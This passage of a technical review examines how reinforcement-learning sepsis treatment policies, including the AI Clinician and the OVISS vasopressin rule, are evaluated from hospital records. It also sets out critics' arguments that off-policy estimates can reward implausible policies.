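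Some findings went against common belief. Doubly robust methods were not reliably better than plain fitted Q-evaluation, and were sometimes much worse, especially when the researchers had to estimate the recorded policy or when outcomes were random. The difference between the two policies sometimes mattered more than the length of the sequences. In one pair of experiments, longer sequences made the estimates 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them 100 times less accurate. Infrequent rewards also hurt every method that multiplies weights.

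It is hard to tell which method suits sepsis best. Outcomes are random, the reward comes once, and researchers have to estimate the clinicians' policy, all of which favours fitted Q-evaluation. But the state surely leaves out information, which favours the hybrids. The racing game is also a reason for caution. Its sequences were very long and its rewards rare, and no prediction-based method convincingly beat the simple average of the recorded rewards, which in a hospital would be the value of the clinicians' policy.

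Tang and Wiens ran a comparison closer to medicine in 2021, on a simulator of sepsis patients with four vital signs, a marker for diabetes and three treatments. Fitted Q-evaluation came closest to the true values and ranked candidate policies best. Estimates from weighted importance sampling spanned almost the entire possible range. The model-based method consistently underestimated policy values, whereas Gottesman and colleagues found that it overestimated them on real patients, so the direction of its bias does not carry over from one dataset to another. The weighted doubly robust estimator ranked policies worse than either of the two methods it combines. The simulated doctors chose treatments completely at random, which gives far better overlap than data from any hospital would.

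Recent work has focused largely on the ratios of state frequencies in the table, also called marginalized importance weights. This approach replaces the long product with a single ratio, which is how often patients reach a given state under the target policy divided by how often they reach it under the recorded one. That ratio is hard to estimate. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the estimated ratios after fitting them. The average error in a policy's estimated value fell from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a collection of mostly simulated robot tasks, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on the task of balancing a pole on a cart.

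Health care has no shared equivalent of these test problems. According to *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in the field, evaluation remains largely inconsistent across studies, and a standard benchmark is urgently needed.

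## The case that learned policies beat clinicians: the AI Clinician and its successors

The best-known claim that a learned policy beats clinicians concerns the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. Matthieu Komorowski, a doctor at Imperial College London, published it in 2018 with colleagues there and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Philips. Most of its successors divide time and define treatments in much the same way.

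### Building the AI Clinician

The developers learned the policy from MIMIC-III, the Boston database, and kept the eICU Research Institute database (eRI) for the final test. eRI is the much larger Philips collection from which the public eICU database is a sample. They included adults with a suspected infection and a score of at least 2 on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. MIMIC-III had 17,083 eligible admissions, with 11.3% of patients dying in hospital and 18.9% within 90 days. eRI had 79,073, with 16.4% dying in hospital.

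The AI Clinician study excluded patients whose doctors had apparently stopped trying to save them, because a policy might otherwise learn from doses that weren't meant to keep the patient alive. It also excluded 331 of eRI's 459 intensive care units because they recorded fluids or vasopressors too rarely, and a patient whose infusion wasn't recorded looks the same in the data as one who received none.

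The researchers took 48 variables from each stay, covering at most 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and divided them into four-hour steps. Within each step they averaged measurements such as heart rate and added up quantities such as urine output. If a value was missing, they carried the last one forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps in MIMIC-III from the most similar patients. A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour summaries into 750 groups of similar readings, and each group is one patient state. With more than 1,000 groups, many would have contained too few patients to learn from. Two further states represent discharge and death.

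The treatments form the usual grid of 25, with these levels:

| Level | Highest vasopressor dose in the step (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | Total fluid in the step (millilitres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 50 |
| 2 | 0.08 to 0.22 | 50 to 180 |
| 3 | 0.22 to 0.45 | 180 to 530 |
| 4 | Above 0.45 | Above 530 |

The developers converted all vasopressors to norepinephrine-equivalent doses. When the policy picks a dose level, it recommends the median dose within that level. The reward is again +100 for survival and −100 for death, but the discount factor is 0.99, so a late death counts nearly as much as an early one.

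To learn the policy, the developers estimated the transition frequencies $\hat p(s' \mid s,a)$ by counting, as in model-based evaluation. These give the expected future reward of a treatment under any policy $\pi$:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

where $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching state $s'$. An algorithm called policy iteration then improves the policy in rounds:

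1. Start with a random policy.
2. Compute the value of every state under the current policy.
3. In each state, switch to the treatment with the highest $Q$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state changes its treatment.

Suppose that in one state doctors gave a low dose of vasopressor 200 times, after which 120 patients moved to a state worth 60 and 80 to a state worth 20. The low dose is then worth 0.99 × (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20), or about 43.6. Another 25 patients got a high dose, and 20 of them moved to the better state, which makes the high dose worth about 51.5. Policy iteration chooses the high dose. If five of those 20 patients had moved to the worse state instead, the two doses would have been worth the same.

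A policy that chooses among up to 25 treatments in each of 750 states will pick a fair number that look good only by chance. To reduce this risk, the developers limited the policy to treatments that doctors gave fairly often and ignored any transition that occurred fewer than five times.

They then repeated the whole procedure 500 times, each time with a different random sample of 80% of the MIMIC-III data. Each run grouped the patients differently and so produced a different policy. They softened each policy so that it gave its recommended treatment 99% of the time, then evaluated it on the remaining 20% of the data by weighted importance sampling. They kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound on its value. That bound was above the 95% upper bound for the clinicians.

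This rule is conservative for each candidate but less so for the winner, because the highest of 500 noisy estimates is likely to be inflated by chance. The test on eRI is therefore stronger evidence, since the developers had not used those patients to learn or choose the policy.

### Results on the second database

On eRI, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the clinicians and 84.5 for the learned policy. The middle half of 2,000 bootstrap estimates ran from 54.7 to 58.8 for the clinicians and from 84.3 to 87.7 for the policy.

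These values can be converted into mortality rates. Over a full 72 hours, or 18 steps, discounting reduces a survivor's reward of 100 to about 84. At eRI's actual mortality of 16.4%, the clinicians' value should then be about 56, which matches the estimate. The same conversion gives the learned policy a mortality of zero. Many stays were shorter, which leaves room for some deaths, but even with an average of 12 steps its mortality would be only about 2%. The developers did not claim a reduction this large. They wrote that cutting sepsis deaths by even a small percentage would save tens of thousands of lives a year. The size of the gap is hard to believe, so the case for the learned policy has to rest on the gap's direction.

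The developers also tested how much the result depended on their choices. The database records laboratory results at the time the blood was drawn, so the policy sometimes used results before the doctors could have seen them. Moving the slower tests four hours later hardly changed the estimate (85.1). The developers then kept the policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' probabilities from 500 different groupings of patients. The policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of these runs. In the rest, the intervals overlapped or the order was reversed, so the advantage depended partly on how the developers had modelled the doctors.

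On average, the AI Clinician recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in eRI received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. The doctors' vasopressor dose was very close to the recommended one 58% of the time. When it differed, it was below the recommended dose in three cases out of four, by a median of 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The doctors' fluid dose was close to the recommended one only about 36% of the time, and it was above the recommended dose about as often as below it.

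These differences also allow an agreement analysis, which compares deaths among patients whose recorded doses were close to the policy's advice with deaths among the others. For both treatments, mortality in eRI was lowest where the average gap between recorded and recommended doses was smallest, and it rose steadily as the gap grew in either direction. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis*, Komorowski (2019) added a British database as a further test and again found the lowest mortality where the doses matched. An agreement analysis needs no importance weights, but it does not adjust for how ill the patients were, a limitation that later critics emphasized.

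The developers had several reasons to believe their result. The policy did well on patients from hospitals whose data had not been used to build it. In MIMIC-III, mortality was lower when the doctors' treatment had a higher expected reward, which suggests that the model had learned something real about the patients' risk. The policy seemed to rely on measurements that a doctor would also consider. Its advice fitted earlier observational work that linked large fluid volumes to worse outcomes and suggested that an early low dose of vasopressor might help avoid them. The developers still called for prospective evaluation in clinical trials.

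### Neural networks in place of groups

A table of 750 states treats all patients in the same state as identical. Before the AI Clinician was published, some of its developers were already working on policies that avoid this by using the measurements directly. They used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the expected future reward of each treatment from a patient's measurements. Its training resembles fitted Q-evaluation, except that each training target assumes the next treatment will be the one with the highest estimated reward, rather than the one chosen by the policy being evaluated. Simple versions overestimate rewards because the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. The "dueling double" version common in sepsis research uses a second network to reduce this error, and separately estimates how well the patient is doing and how much the treatment adds.

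Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, trained such networks on 17,898 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They estimated the value of two learned policies with a doubly robust estimator and then converted each value into a mortality rate, a step that several later studies copied. To do this, they estimated the expected reward of the treatments doctors had chosen, grouped the recorded time steps into ranges of that estimate, and calculated the share in each range that came from patients who died. They then read each policy's mortality off the resulting curve. The estimated mortality was 13.9% for the clinicians, close to the 13.7% of test patients who actually died, and 12.8% and 11.2% for the learned policies.

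The abstract claims a reduction in mortality of up to 3.6 percentage points. The best estimate is 2.7 points, and 3.6 comes from adding the margins of error on the two mortality rates being compared (0.5 and 0.4). The estimate also assumes that patients under the new policy would die at the same rate as recorded patients with the same expected reward. When doctors' doses were compared with the policies' recommendations, mortality was generally lowest where the doses matched. But for the policy with the larger estimated gain, mortality fell as the doctors' fluid doses moved away from the recommended ones.

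A few months later Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, added small rewards for a falling SOFA score or lactate and analyzed patients separately by severity. Among the moderately ill (SOFA from 5 to 15), mortality was low where clinicians' doses matched the policy's. Among the sickest, mortality was not lowest where doses matched, and the researchers advised against relying on the policy for these patients. They estimated a higher value for their policy than for the clinicians', but warned that they could not easily give statistical guarantees. Because they had not softened their policy, many of the importance weights were zero, and the doubly robust estimate often reduced to the outcome model alone.

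The same warning applies to a doubly robust estimate for any unsoftened policy of this kind. Although it uses the doubly robust formula, the estimate may still be an uncorrected prediction for most patients.

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018), Raghu, Komorowski and Singh trained a network to predict how a patient's measurements would change over the next four hours, then trained a policy on the simulated patients. The policy started as a copy of the clinicians' policy and changed in small steps. The simulator was less reliable for the mildest and most severe cases, so they also tried blends that used the learned policy for some patients and the clinicians' policy for the rest.

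The reward for survival was 15, and the clinicians' actual value was 9.9. The learned policy alone reached 10.8 by weighted importance sampling and 11.5 by the weighted doubly robust estimator. The best blend, which used the learned policy only for the moderately ill, reached 12.1 and 12.8. The opposite blend, which left the moderately ill to the clinicians, scored about 7.6 on both. A third estimator, which relied on a regression model alone, put all of them between 9.33 and 9.36, showing almost no difference. The researchers thought the agreement between the first two estimators might be enough to conclude that the best blend was better. But those two use the same importance weights, so their results are not independent.

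### From Boston to Amsterdam, and from 2.7 points to 14

Hospitals without enough data of their own would have to import a policy from elsewhere. In *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model for optimizing haemodynamic treatment*, Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues (2020) tested whether a policy transfers by training a deep Q-network on MIMIC, which comes from Boston, and applying it to AmsterdamUMCdb, a Dutch intensive care database. The learned policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors on both databases, even though the patients and the doctors' habits differed markedly. Like the AI Clinician, it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors gave. Success in a second health system is better evidence than success on another split of the Boston data, because a policy fitted to one hospital's recording habits should do worse in Amsterdam.

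Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, concentrated on the reward. Researchers who add intermediate rewards must choose which measurements count and how much. Yu and Huang used a decision-tree method to find the measurements most closely tied to death, which were blood oxygen level and clotting time. They combined these with indicators from the sepsis definitions and inferred the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what reward would explain the doctors' recorded behaviour. Their data covered 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III in one-hour steps.

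They tried seven versions of the reward. The best produced a policy with an estimated mortality of 11.3%, against 14.5% for the clinicians, and they emphasize this gain of 3.2 points. Estimates for the other six policies ranged from 12.2% to 17.2%, and two were worse than the clinicians' mortality. The choice of reward thus moved the estimate by almost six points, about twice the claimed gain. The worst result came from a reward based on blood pressure and lactate, which are sensible things for a doctor to watch. Across all seven rewards, the learned policies generally recommended about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the doctors gave.

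The largest claim comes from WD3QNE, a deep Q-network published in 2023 that follows the doctors' choices in patients with a SOFA score below 5. Its developers used 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions, the same number as the AI Clinician, and the same kind of conversion to turn a doubly robust value into a survival rate. They estimated survival under the policy at 97.8%, compared with 83.3% for clinicians. On 1,500 patients from the Philips data, whom they chose for having few missing values, they estimated survival at 95.8%.

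In other words, better doses of two treatments would prevent seven out of every eight deaths. The randomized trials of fluid volume and vasopressor timing found no difference in mortality. A policy that adjusts doses to each patient might do better than either arm, but a gain that large seems very unlikely. The standard "dueling double" network, which had no guidance from doctors, also reached 96.5% in the same comparison, so the figure probably owes more to the shared evaluation method than to the new algorithm.

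Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) used the strongest wording, in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, and reported a higher recovery rate for their learned policy than for the clinicians. Their algorithm can take risk into account because it learns the distribution of possible rewards for each treatment, while others learn only the average.

Other researchers have become more careful about how far a policy may stray from the records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) explains that a policy that imitates doctors stays close to the evidence but ignores outcomes, while one that maximizes value uses outcomes but drifts towards treatments that researchers cannot verify from the records. The blended policies of 2018 were an early compromise. *Offline Reinforcement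 Learning for Sepsis Management* builds the compromise into training, with a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the doctors' choices. Its policy, which again uses 48 variables and 25 treatments, had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' by weighted importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and the weighted doubly robust estimator. A policy closer to the doctors' is easier to evaluate, because more recorded patients received what it recommends, but it has less room to improve on the doctors' choices.

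### Corticosteroids

Other sepsis treatments besides fluids and vasopressors are also uncertain, and researchers have learned policies for controlling blood sugar and for when to start vasopressin. Doctors have disagreed for decades about corticosteroids, which dampen inflammation and help vasopressors work. Several trials found that the steroids shorten shock, but the results on survival conflict.

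Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, used data from 3,051 admissions in AmsterdamUMCdb. They described each patient's day with 277 variables and allowed one of five dose levels per day, from none to more than 300 milligrams of hydrocortisone or its equivalent. The reward depended on whether the patient survived intensive care. The learned policy withheld steroids on 62% of days, compared with 52% for the doctors, and the difference was clearest in septic shock, where doctors use steroids most. The 95% lower bound of the policy's estimated value was above the doctors' average.

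The agreement analysis also favored the policy. On days when doctors followed the policy's advice, 22.4% of patients went on to die, against 28.3% on other days. The gap came mainly from days when the policy advised no steroids (25.9% against 32.2%). When it advised steroids, the rates were nearly equal (33.0% against 34.3%). The overall and separate figures must come from different sets of days, because an overall rate cannot be lower than the rates in both of its parts.

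Doctors give steroids mostly to patients in severe shock, who die more often whatever the treatment. Bologheanu and colleagues expected this to push the learned policy towards withholding the drug. The main finding, that the policy advises fewer steroids, could therefore mean that doctors overuse steroids or that the 277 variables don't fully capture how ill the treated patients were.

### The estimates together

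| Policy | Patients | Estimator | Learned policy against clinicians | Doses compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues, May 2017 | 17,898, MIMIC-III | Doubly robust, converted into mortality | Mortality 11.2% against 13.9% | Vasopressors similarly rare |
| AI Clinician, 2018 | 17,083, MIMIC-III; tested on 79,073, eRI | Weighted importance sampling | Value 84.5 against 56.9 | Less fluid, more vasopressor |
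| Raghu and colleagues, 2018 (best blend) | 17,898, MIMIC-III | Weighted importance sampling; weighted doubly robust; regression alone | Value 12.1 and 12.8 against 9.9; no difference by regression | Same as clinicians in the mildest and sickest |
| Roggeveen and colleagues, 2020 | MIMIC and AmsterdamUMCdb | Off-policy evaluation on both | Higher on both | Less fluid, more vasopressor |
| Yu and Huang, 2023 (best of seven) | 14,012, MIMIC-III | Doubly robust, converted into mortality | Mortality 11.3% against 14.5% | Less fluid, less vasopressor |
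| WD3QNE, 2023 | 17,083, MIMIC-III; tested on 1,500, eICU | Doubly robust, converted into survival | Mortality 2.2% against 16.7% | Clinicians' choices guide it in mild sepsis |
| Bologheanu and colleagues, 2023 | 3,051, AmsterdamUMCdb | Lower confidence bound | Lower bound above clinicians' average | Fewer corticosteroids |

Defenders of learned policies can make a good case from this table that doesn't depend on any single number being right. Doctors' doses vary so widely that there is presumably room for improvement, and a large database is a reasonable place to look for it. The estimates favour the learned policies in data from Boston, from hospitals across the United States and from Amsterdam, with grouped states, neural networks and simulators, and under several estimators. If the estimates were only noise, about half of them should favour the clinicians. The policies' advice is also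 medically plausible, and their advice on fluids is fairly consistent. The AI Clinician, Roggeveen's policy and Yu and Huang's policy all give less fluid than the doctors did.

The studies are not fully independent. All except the corticosteroid study start from MIMIC data, and many use the same grid of treatments, so a shared bias would push their results in the same direction. Each study also searched for a policy with a high estimated value, so the high estimates are not very surprising.

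The learned policies disagree about vasopressors. According to the AI Clinician, doctors mostly err by giving too little, and patients who got too little died more often. Yu and Huang's policies give about a third less than doctors do, and the best of them has an estimated mortality three percentage points lower than the doctors'. Both can be right only if some patients need more vasopressor and others need less. Neither study tested its advice against a policy that departs from doctors' dosing in the opposite direction.

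## The strongest recent case: a learned rule for starting vasopressin

Learned policies that set fluid and vasopressor doses together disagree about whether doctors give too much vasopressor or too little. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) addresses only when, if ever, to add vasopressin for a patient in septic shock who is already on norepinephrine. The study, known as OVISS, is the one the 2026 guideline panel cites. It covers 14,453 patients in 232 American hospitals, and the researchers checked their result in more ways than most earlier researchers had.

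### One decision an hour

The researchers learned the rule from 3,608 patients treated at five California hospitals between 2012 and 2023. They held back another 628 patients from the same hospitals for a first test. The main test used 10,217 patients from elsewhere: 3,056 from MIMIC-IV, 910 from eICU and 6,251 from 18 hospitals of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. About 41% of these outside patients died in hospital.

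Each record starts one hour after the onset of shock and runs in one-hour steps for at most 120 hours. It ends earlier if the patient dies, leaves intensive care or goes 12 hours without norepinephrine. The state combines baseline characteristics with 14 measurements that change over time, such as lactate, urine output and the norepinephrine dose. The rule decides only whether to start vasopressin, not its dose or when to stop it.

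The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website where intensive care doctors appraise new studies, lists the rewards:

- −20 if the patient dies
- +1 for each hour the patient survives
- +3 if the SOFA score falls over the next six hours
- +1 if lactate falls over the next six hours
- +1 if the norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours
- +1 if a mean arterial pressure below 65 rises to 65 or more over the next four hours

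The discount factor is 0.99. The learning algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, assumes the best next action at every step, as the deep Q-networks do.

This is how the rule compared with the doctors in the three outside datasets (the last four rows are medians at the moment of starting vasopressin):

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
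| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (millimoles per litre) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule mainly changes who gets vasopressin. It shifts the timing by only an hour, and in the Boston data it starts the drug an hour later than the doctors did.

The rule's value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, exceeded the clinicians' by 31 (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Kalimouttou and colleagues describe the results as consistent across the datasets. But among the 628 held-out California patients, the difference was 15 (95% confidence interval −48 to 129), so the rule has no demonstrated advantage over the doctors whose records it was learned from. One reason is the small sample. Another may be that doctors there already started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14, below the rule's 0.20, while those in Pittsburgh waited until 0.6. The algorithm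 may have partly learned how Californian doctors practise.

### Points of reward and odds of death

The 31 is in points of the composite reward. The ±100 reward of earlier studies could be roughly converted into mortality, but here patients can earn points in ways that have little to do with survival. In an example from The Bottom Line, leaving aside the smaller rewards, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours, because 44 − 20 = 24. A patient who recovers quickly also earns less than one who recovers slowly.

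Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use OVISS as the worked example in a guide to reading AI studies. They warn that small rewards can accumulate over many hours until they outweigh the penalty for death. This is a concern with vasopressin because it raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, and the reward gives points for both. Randomized trials have shown that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine-type drugs, but their evidence on deaths is weak (Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04). A rule that gives almost everyone vasopressin could therefore score higher without preventing any deaths.

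Kalimouttou and colleagues also report a gain for each of the five components, including 29 for in-hospital mortality. These gains add up to 149, so they can't be shares of the 31, and the 29 isn't a number of lives either.

The mortality result comes from a separate analysis, in which the researchers marked each patient-hour by whether the doctors' decision matched the rule's advice. They fitted a logistic regression for death across these hours, weighting patients by how likely they were to receive the treatment they got, given their recorded condition. Agreement with the rule was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). If that ratio applied to a whole stay, a mortality of 40% would fall to about 35%. Adjusting for severity makes this agreement analysis much better than the AI Clinician's unadjusted version. However, it still compares patients whose doctors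 acted differently, and it does not estimate how many would die if a hospital adopted the rule.

The same regression gave an odds ratio of 1.00 for needing a ventilator and 0.47 (0.46 to 0.49) for needing dialysis or similar kidney support. Halving the odds of needing dialysis is a very large effect for the timing of one drug, which makes it more likely that the two groups also differed in some other way.

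### 87% against 31%

Off-policy evaluation is much better suited to a yes-or-no decision than to a grid of doses. This rule makes no further decisions after vasopressin starts, so a stay can follow at most 121 courses, with a start in one of the 120 hours or no start at all. The 25-dose grid allows about $10^{25}$ courses over 18 four-hour steps. The clinicians' policy is also easier to estimate when it has only two options.

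The weights stay smaller too. Suppose doctors have a 3% chance of starting vasopressin in each hour when the rule advises waiting, and a 10% chance in the hour when it advises starting. A patient who waits ten hours and then gets the drug on the rule's schedule has a weight of

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.97}\right)^{10} \times \frac{1}{0.1} \approx 14$$

On the grid, a patient whose doctors matched a policy for 13 steps, with a probability of 0.4 at each step, would have a weight of about 149,000.

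Even so, overlap with this rule is small. It would have started vasopressin in 8,884 of the outside patients. Doctors gave the drug to 2,362 of them at some point, but started it in the recommended hour for only 338, about 4% of the 8,884. The rule never advised vasopressin for the other 1,333 patients. Doctors gave it to 3,186 patients in total, which implies that 824 of these 1,333 received it and 509 did not. The treatment therefore matched the rule throughout for 847 patients (338 plus 509), or 8% of the total. Everyone else gets a weight of zero or, if the rule is softened, usually a very small one.

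The regression uses data from far more patients, because a stay can agree with the rule in some hours and not in others. But there are few hours in which doctors started vasopressin when they were unlikely to, and each of those gets a high weight. The researchers capped the weights to keep the result stable. Capping adds bias, so The Bottom Line asks how many weights they capped. It also objects that fitted Q-iteration had no penalty for choosing treatments that doctors rarely gave in a similar state.

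Most of the rule's extra vasopressin would go to patients whom doctors left on norepinephrine alone, and the rule starts the drug when patients are less ill than those who usually get it. The evidence on how vasopressin affects such patients comes from the minority who received it, and their doctors may have had a particular reason to give it. The evidence is better in Boston than in Pittsburgh because doctors gave the drug to nearly half of the patients in Boston and about a quarter in Pittsburgh.

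### Checks on confounding

Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that the records lack things that could affect both treatment and survival, including the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control. Murray and colleagues add antibiotics and culture results to that list. Doctors give vasopressin to their sickest patients, and *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (2026) reports crude mortality of 53.8% with vasopressin added and 38.1% on norepinephrine alone. Incomplete adjustment for severity should therefore make following a rule that advises more vasopressin look harmful. Following it looked beneficial instead, which is probably the best argument for taking the 0.81 seriously.

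The researchers' first check was the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to produce the whole result. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the usual method takes the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio and inverts it if it is below 1. Here that gives $RR = 1/\sqrt{0.81} \approx 1.11$, and

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} \approx 1.46$$

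After adjustment for everything in the data, an unmeasured factor associated with both agreement and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each would be enough to explain the whole association. The same calculation for the end of the interval nearest to 1 (0.91) gives about 1.27, so a factor of that strength would make the result statistically insignificant.

The paper mistakenly describes the worrying factor as one that raises both the chance of following the rule and the chance of death. Such a factor would hide a benefit. A false benefit could come from a factor that makes doctors more likely to follow the rule and patients less likely to die. An attentive team that gives antibiotics promptly, watches closely and adds vasopressin early would fit, and the paper lists closer monitoring among the possible explanations for its result. With an E-value of 1.46, a fairly weak factor of this kind could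 explain the result.

Adjusting for characteristics of the hospital and the intensive care unit addresses part of this problem. In the Pittsburgh data the odds ratio was then 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01), which Kalimouttou and colleagues call consistent with the main result, although the interval now includes 1. The adjustment can remove recorded differences between hospitals, but not differences between a good night shift and an overstretched one in the same unit.

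The researchers also ran two tests for effects where none should exist. In one, they replaced death with a meaningless outcome, whether death fell in an odd or an even hour, and found no association with following the rule (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). This test can expose a faulty analysis, but it reveals almost nothing about confounding, because neither severity of illness nor quality of care should affect whether a death falls in an odd or an even hour. In the other, they replaced the rule with an arbitrary one, to start vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock, and found no association with death (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). This is stronger evidence against confounding, because if attentive teams explained the whole benefit of the learned rule, an arbitrary early start should have looked beneficial too. The result also counts against reading OVISS as evidence that earlier vasopressin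 is better in general.

The researchers also repeated the analysis among patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule advised it, and the results were similar to the main one. With this restriction, doctors' reasons for giving the drug at all can no longer bias the comparison, but their reasons for giving it sooner or later still can. The results were neutral among patients whose doctors had started vasopressin within 12 hours. Since the median start was at five hours, that group includes more than half of everyone who got the drug.

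Choices in the set-up mattered just as much, even though the patients were the same. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). With two-hour steps, or equal weights for the parts of the reward, the results were no longer statistically significant. Murray and colleagues think the equal weights were a poor test because they make death count for even less, and they propose a reward in which the smaller items can never outweigh death.

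### What doctors made of it

The most favorable response to OVISS came from the sepsis section of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM). Its *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025) praises the design and refers to the potential superiority of algorithm-guided decisions over clinical judgment. It cites as support a 2023 analysis of MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, which found lower mortality when doctors started vasopressin at norepinephrine doses below 0.25. That analysis isn't independent support, because MIMIC-IV is also one of the OVISS test sets. The OVISS paper describes only an association, but its senior author, Romain Pirracchio, said in HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* that such a rule "can improve the outcome of patients with septic shock". The paper calls for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule at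 the bedside.

Natalie Achamallah, who directs critical care education at Cottage Health, a Californian hospital group, disagrees that OVISS shows reinforcement learning making these decisions better than clinicians. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, she says the study shows that patients do better when doctors start vasopressin earlier and at lower norepinephrine doses, as the guidelines already advise.

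Her first point is sound. The study compared the rule with the average of many doctors' habits, including those of doctors who start late. It also tested three simple rules, which all did worse than the doctors, but those rules started vasopressin only at a lactate above 4, a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, or low blood pressure more than 12 hours into shock. Murray and colleagues consider these thresholds clinically irrelevant and suggest a lactate above 2, a dose above 0.25, or six hours from onset. Until someone tests those, we can't tell whether the learned rule is better than a simple one.

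Her second point is open to the same doubts as the 0.81. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, reviews an analysis by Sacha and colleagues of 1,409 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU, two of the databases that OVISS used. After adjusting for norepinephrine dose and lactate, Sacha and colleagues found no significant association between death and the time from shock to vasopressin. Patients on more norepinephrine when vasopressin began did die more often, which Rimawi attributes to how ill they were. An advocate of early vasopressin could just as well blame the delay, and the two explanations are hard to separate with records of this kind.

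VANISH, a randomized British trial, has already tried something close to the rule's advice and found no survival benefit. Doctors in the trial started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026), compared with the rule's 0.20. The trial did not use a learned rule to select patients, so better selection could still produce a benefit. VASSPR, a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, studies the threshold itself. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes its design.

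## The case that the published comparisons do not show superiority

Critics of these comparisons mostly accept that doctors could dose fluids and vasopressors better than they do. But they argue that the methods behind the published estimates also give high scores to policies that would plainly harm patients, so a high score is weak evidence that a policy is good.

The AI Clinician paper reports the estimated value of a "zero-drug" policy, which never gives any fluid or vasopressor, in 500 rebuilt versions of the model. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, point out that this policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions. This result is implausible, because it implies that hospitals would save lives by withholding both treatments from every sepsis patient. Gottesman and colleagues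 had reported the same problem a year earlier. Under weighted per-decision importance sampling, never treating anyone appeared to be better than every other policy they tried, including the learned one.

### How an absurd policy earns a high score

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an even more obviously dangerous variant, a policy that never treats the critically ill. An invented example shows why it scores well.

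Of 100 patients, 80 never become critically ill, and 76 of them survive. The other 20 do, and clinicians treat all of them, but only 8 survive. In total, 84 patients survive and 16 die. With the usual reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and no discounting, the value of the clinicians' policy is 84 − 16 = 68.

Now take a policy that copies the doctors for the 80 and never treats the 20. The 80 each get a weight of 1. The 20 get a weight of 0, because their doctors did something the policy would never do. Weighted importance sampling then gives

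$$\frac{76 \times 100 - 4 \times 100}{80} = 90$$

The score rises because the calculation leaves out 12 of the 16 deaths. If all 20 critically ill patients would die without treatment, the policy's true value is 76 − 24 = 52. Ordinary importance sampling divides by 100 and gives 72, which is still higher than the clinicians' score. It counts each patient with no weight as a reward of 0, which on this scale is equivalent to a 50% chance of survival, but the critically ill did worse than that even with treatment.

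Softening the policy to give treatment a 1% probability hardly helps. Doctors almost always treat critically ill patients, so a patient who is critically ill for three steps has a weight of about one in a million. The weights should average about 1 per patient, so their average of 0.8 here is a warning sign, but the shortfall disappears when weighted importance sampling divides the weights by their sum.

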